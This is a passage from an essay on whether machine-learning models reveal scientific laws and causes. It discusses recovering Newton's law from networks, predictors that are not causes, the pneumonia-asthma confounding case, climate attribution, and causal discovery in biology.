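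Researchers sometimes find a law inside a network. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a formula that fitted the values it computed, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Recovering the law was still an achievement, because the network had to estimate the strength of the forces and the masses of the bodies.

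Without such help, a network may predict orbits by other means. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites experiments by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on models that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. The researchers probed these models and consistently failed to find Newtonian mechanics. The models may still have learned some of it, since a probe can miss something that a network encodes in an unexpected form, but the result shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a network has learned the right law. Posner and colleagues conclude that developers should design models to learn reusable mechanisms from the start, instead of hoping to extract them after training.

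### Predictors that are not causes

Suppose we train a network to predict storms using only the unreliable barometer described earlier. The network should learn to give a storm a probability of about 0.37 after a drop and 0.11 otherwise, so changing its input from "no drop" to "drop" raises its output. By Woodward's account, the input causes the output, and an explanation of the network should include this. But pushing the real needle down does not make a storm more likely. Changing the network's input and moving the needle are different interventions, so the effect of the first is no evidence about the effect of the second.

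If we also give the network the air pressure, it should learn not to use the barometer reading, because the reading adds no information about the storm once the pressure is known. People who work with real data rarely know whether they have included every variable like this.

Buijsman describes a case with a more serious danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 on a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because the hospitals in its training data had sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients with asthma died after intensive care, 10 per cent of other patients died on ordinary wards, and 20 per cent of patients with asthma would have died on ordinary wards. The model would correctly learn a risk of 5 per cent for patients with asthma and 10 per cent for the others.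 A hospital that used these predictions to move patients with asthma to ordinary wards would quadruple their death rate.

Buijsman calls the extra care a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. But it seems to lie on the path from asthma to survival, since doctors gave the extra care because of the asthma. In those hospitals, asthma did indirectly lower the risk of death. The mistake would be to expect the lower risk to continue after a hospital changed how it responded to asthma. In Woodward's terms, the relationship is not invariant under that change.

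A better explanation of the model would not remove the problem. Researchers can now extract simple structural causal models from large networks by testing them with interchange interventions, and Buijsman thinks this is a promising way to find *candidate* explanations of the world. But if they extracted one from the pneumonia model, it would correctly show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and that dependence could still fail to hold in patients.

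Scientists can sometimes infer a cause from a learned model when they already know a lot about the subject. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger discuss a model that learned to predict global temperature from the factors that heat or cool the atmosphere. It reproduced the observed warming with the human contribution included but not without it, which supports the claim that human activity is a partial cause. Beisbart points out that this inference requires that no cause omitted from the model changes along with the input. Climate scientists have independent reasons to believe this, whereas someone who had only the barometer network would have none. Even then, the result identifies one cause and does not explain how greenhouse gases trap heat.

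Other methods use machine learning to identify causes, and they too rely on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Buijsman reports that when one of them was run 100 times on the same data, 54 runs correctly identified which of two variables caused the other and 35 reversed the direction. He says that the only sure way to identify causes is to intervene in the world.

Biologists have begun to make that comparison. Posner and colleagues report that some features extracted from protein models with sparse autoencoders match known binding sites, the places where other molecules attach to a protein. The results are less encouraging for models trained on gene activity in single cells. One study of their attention patterns found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others. In another, such models predicted the effects of disturbing a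 cell's genes no better than simpler methods did.
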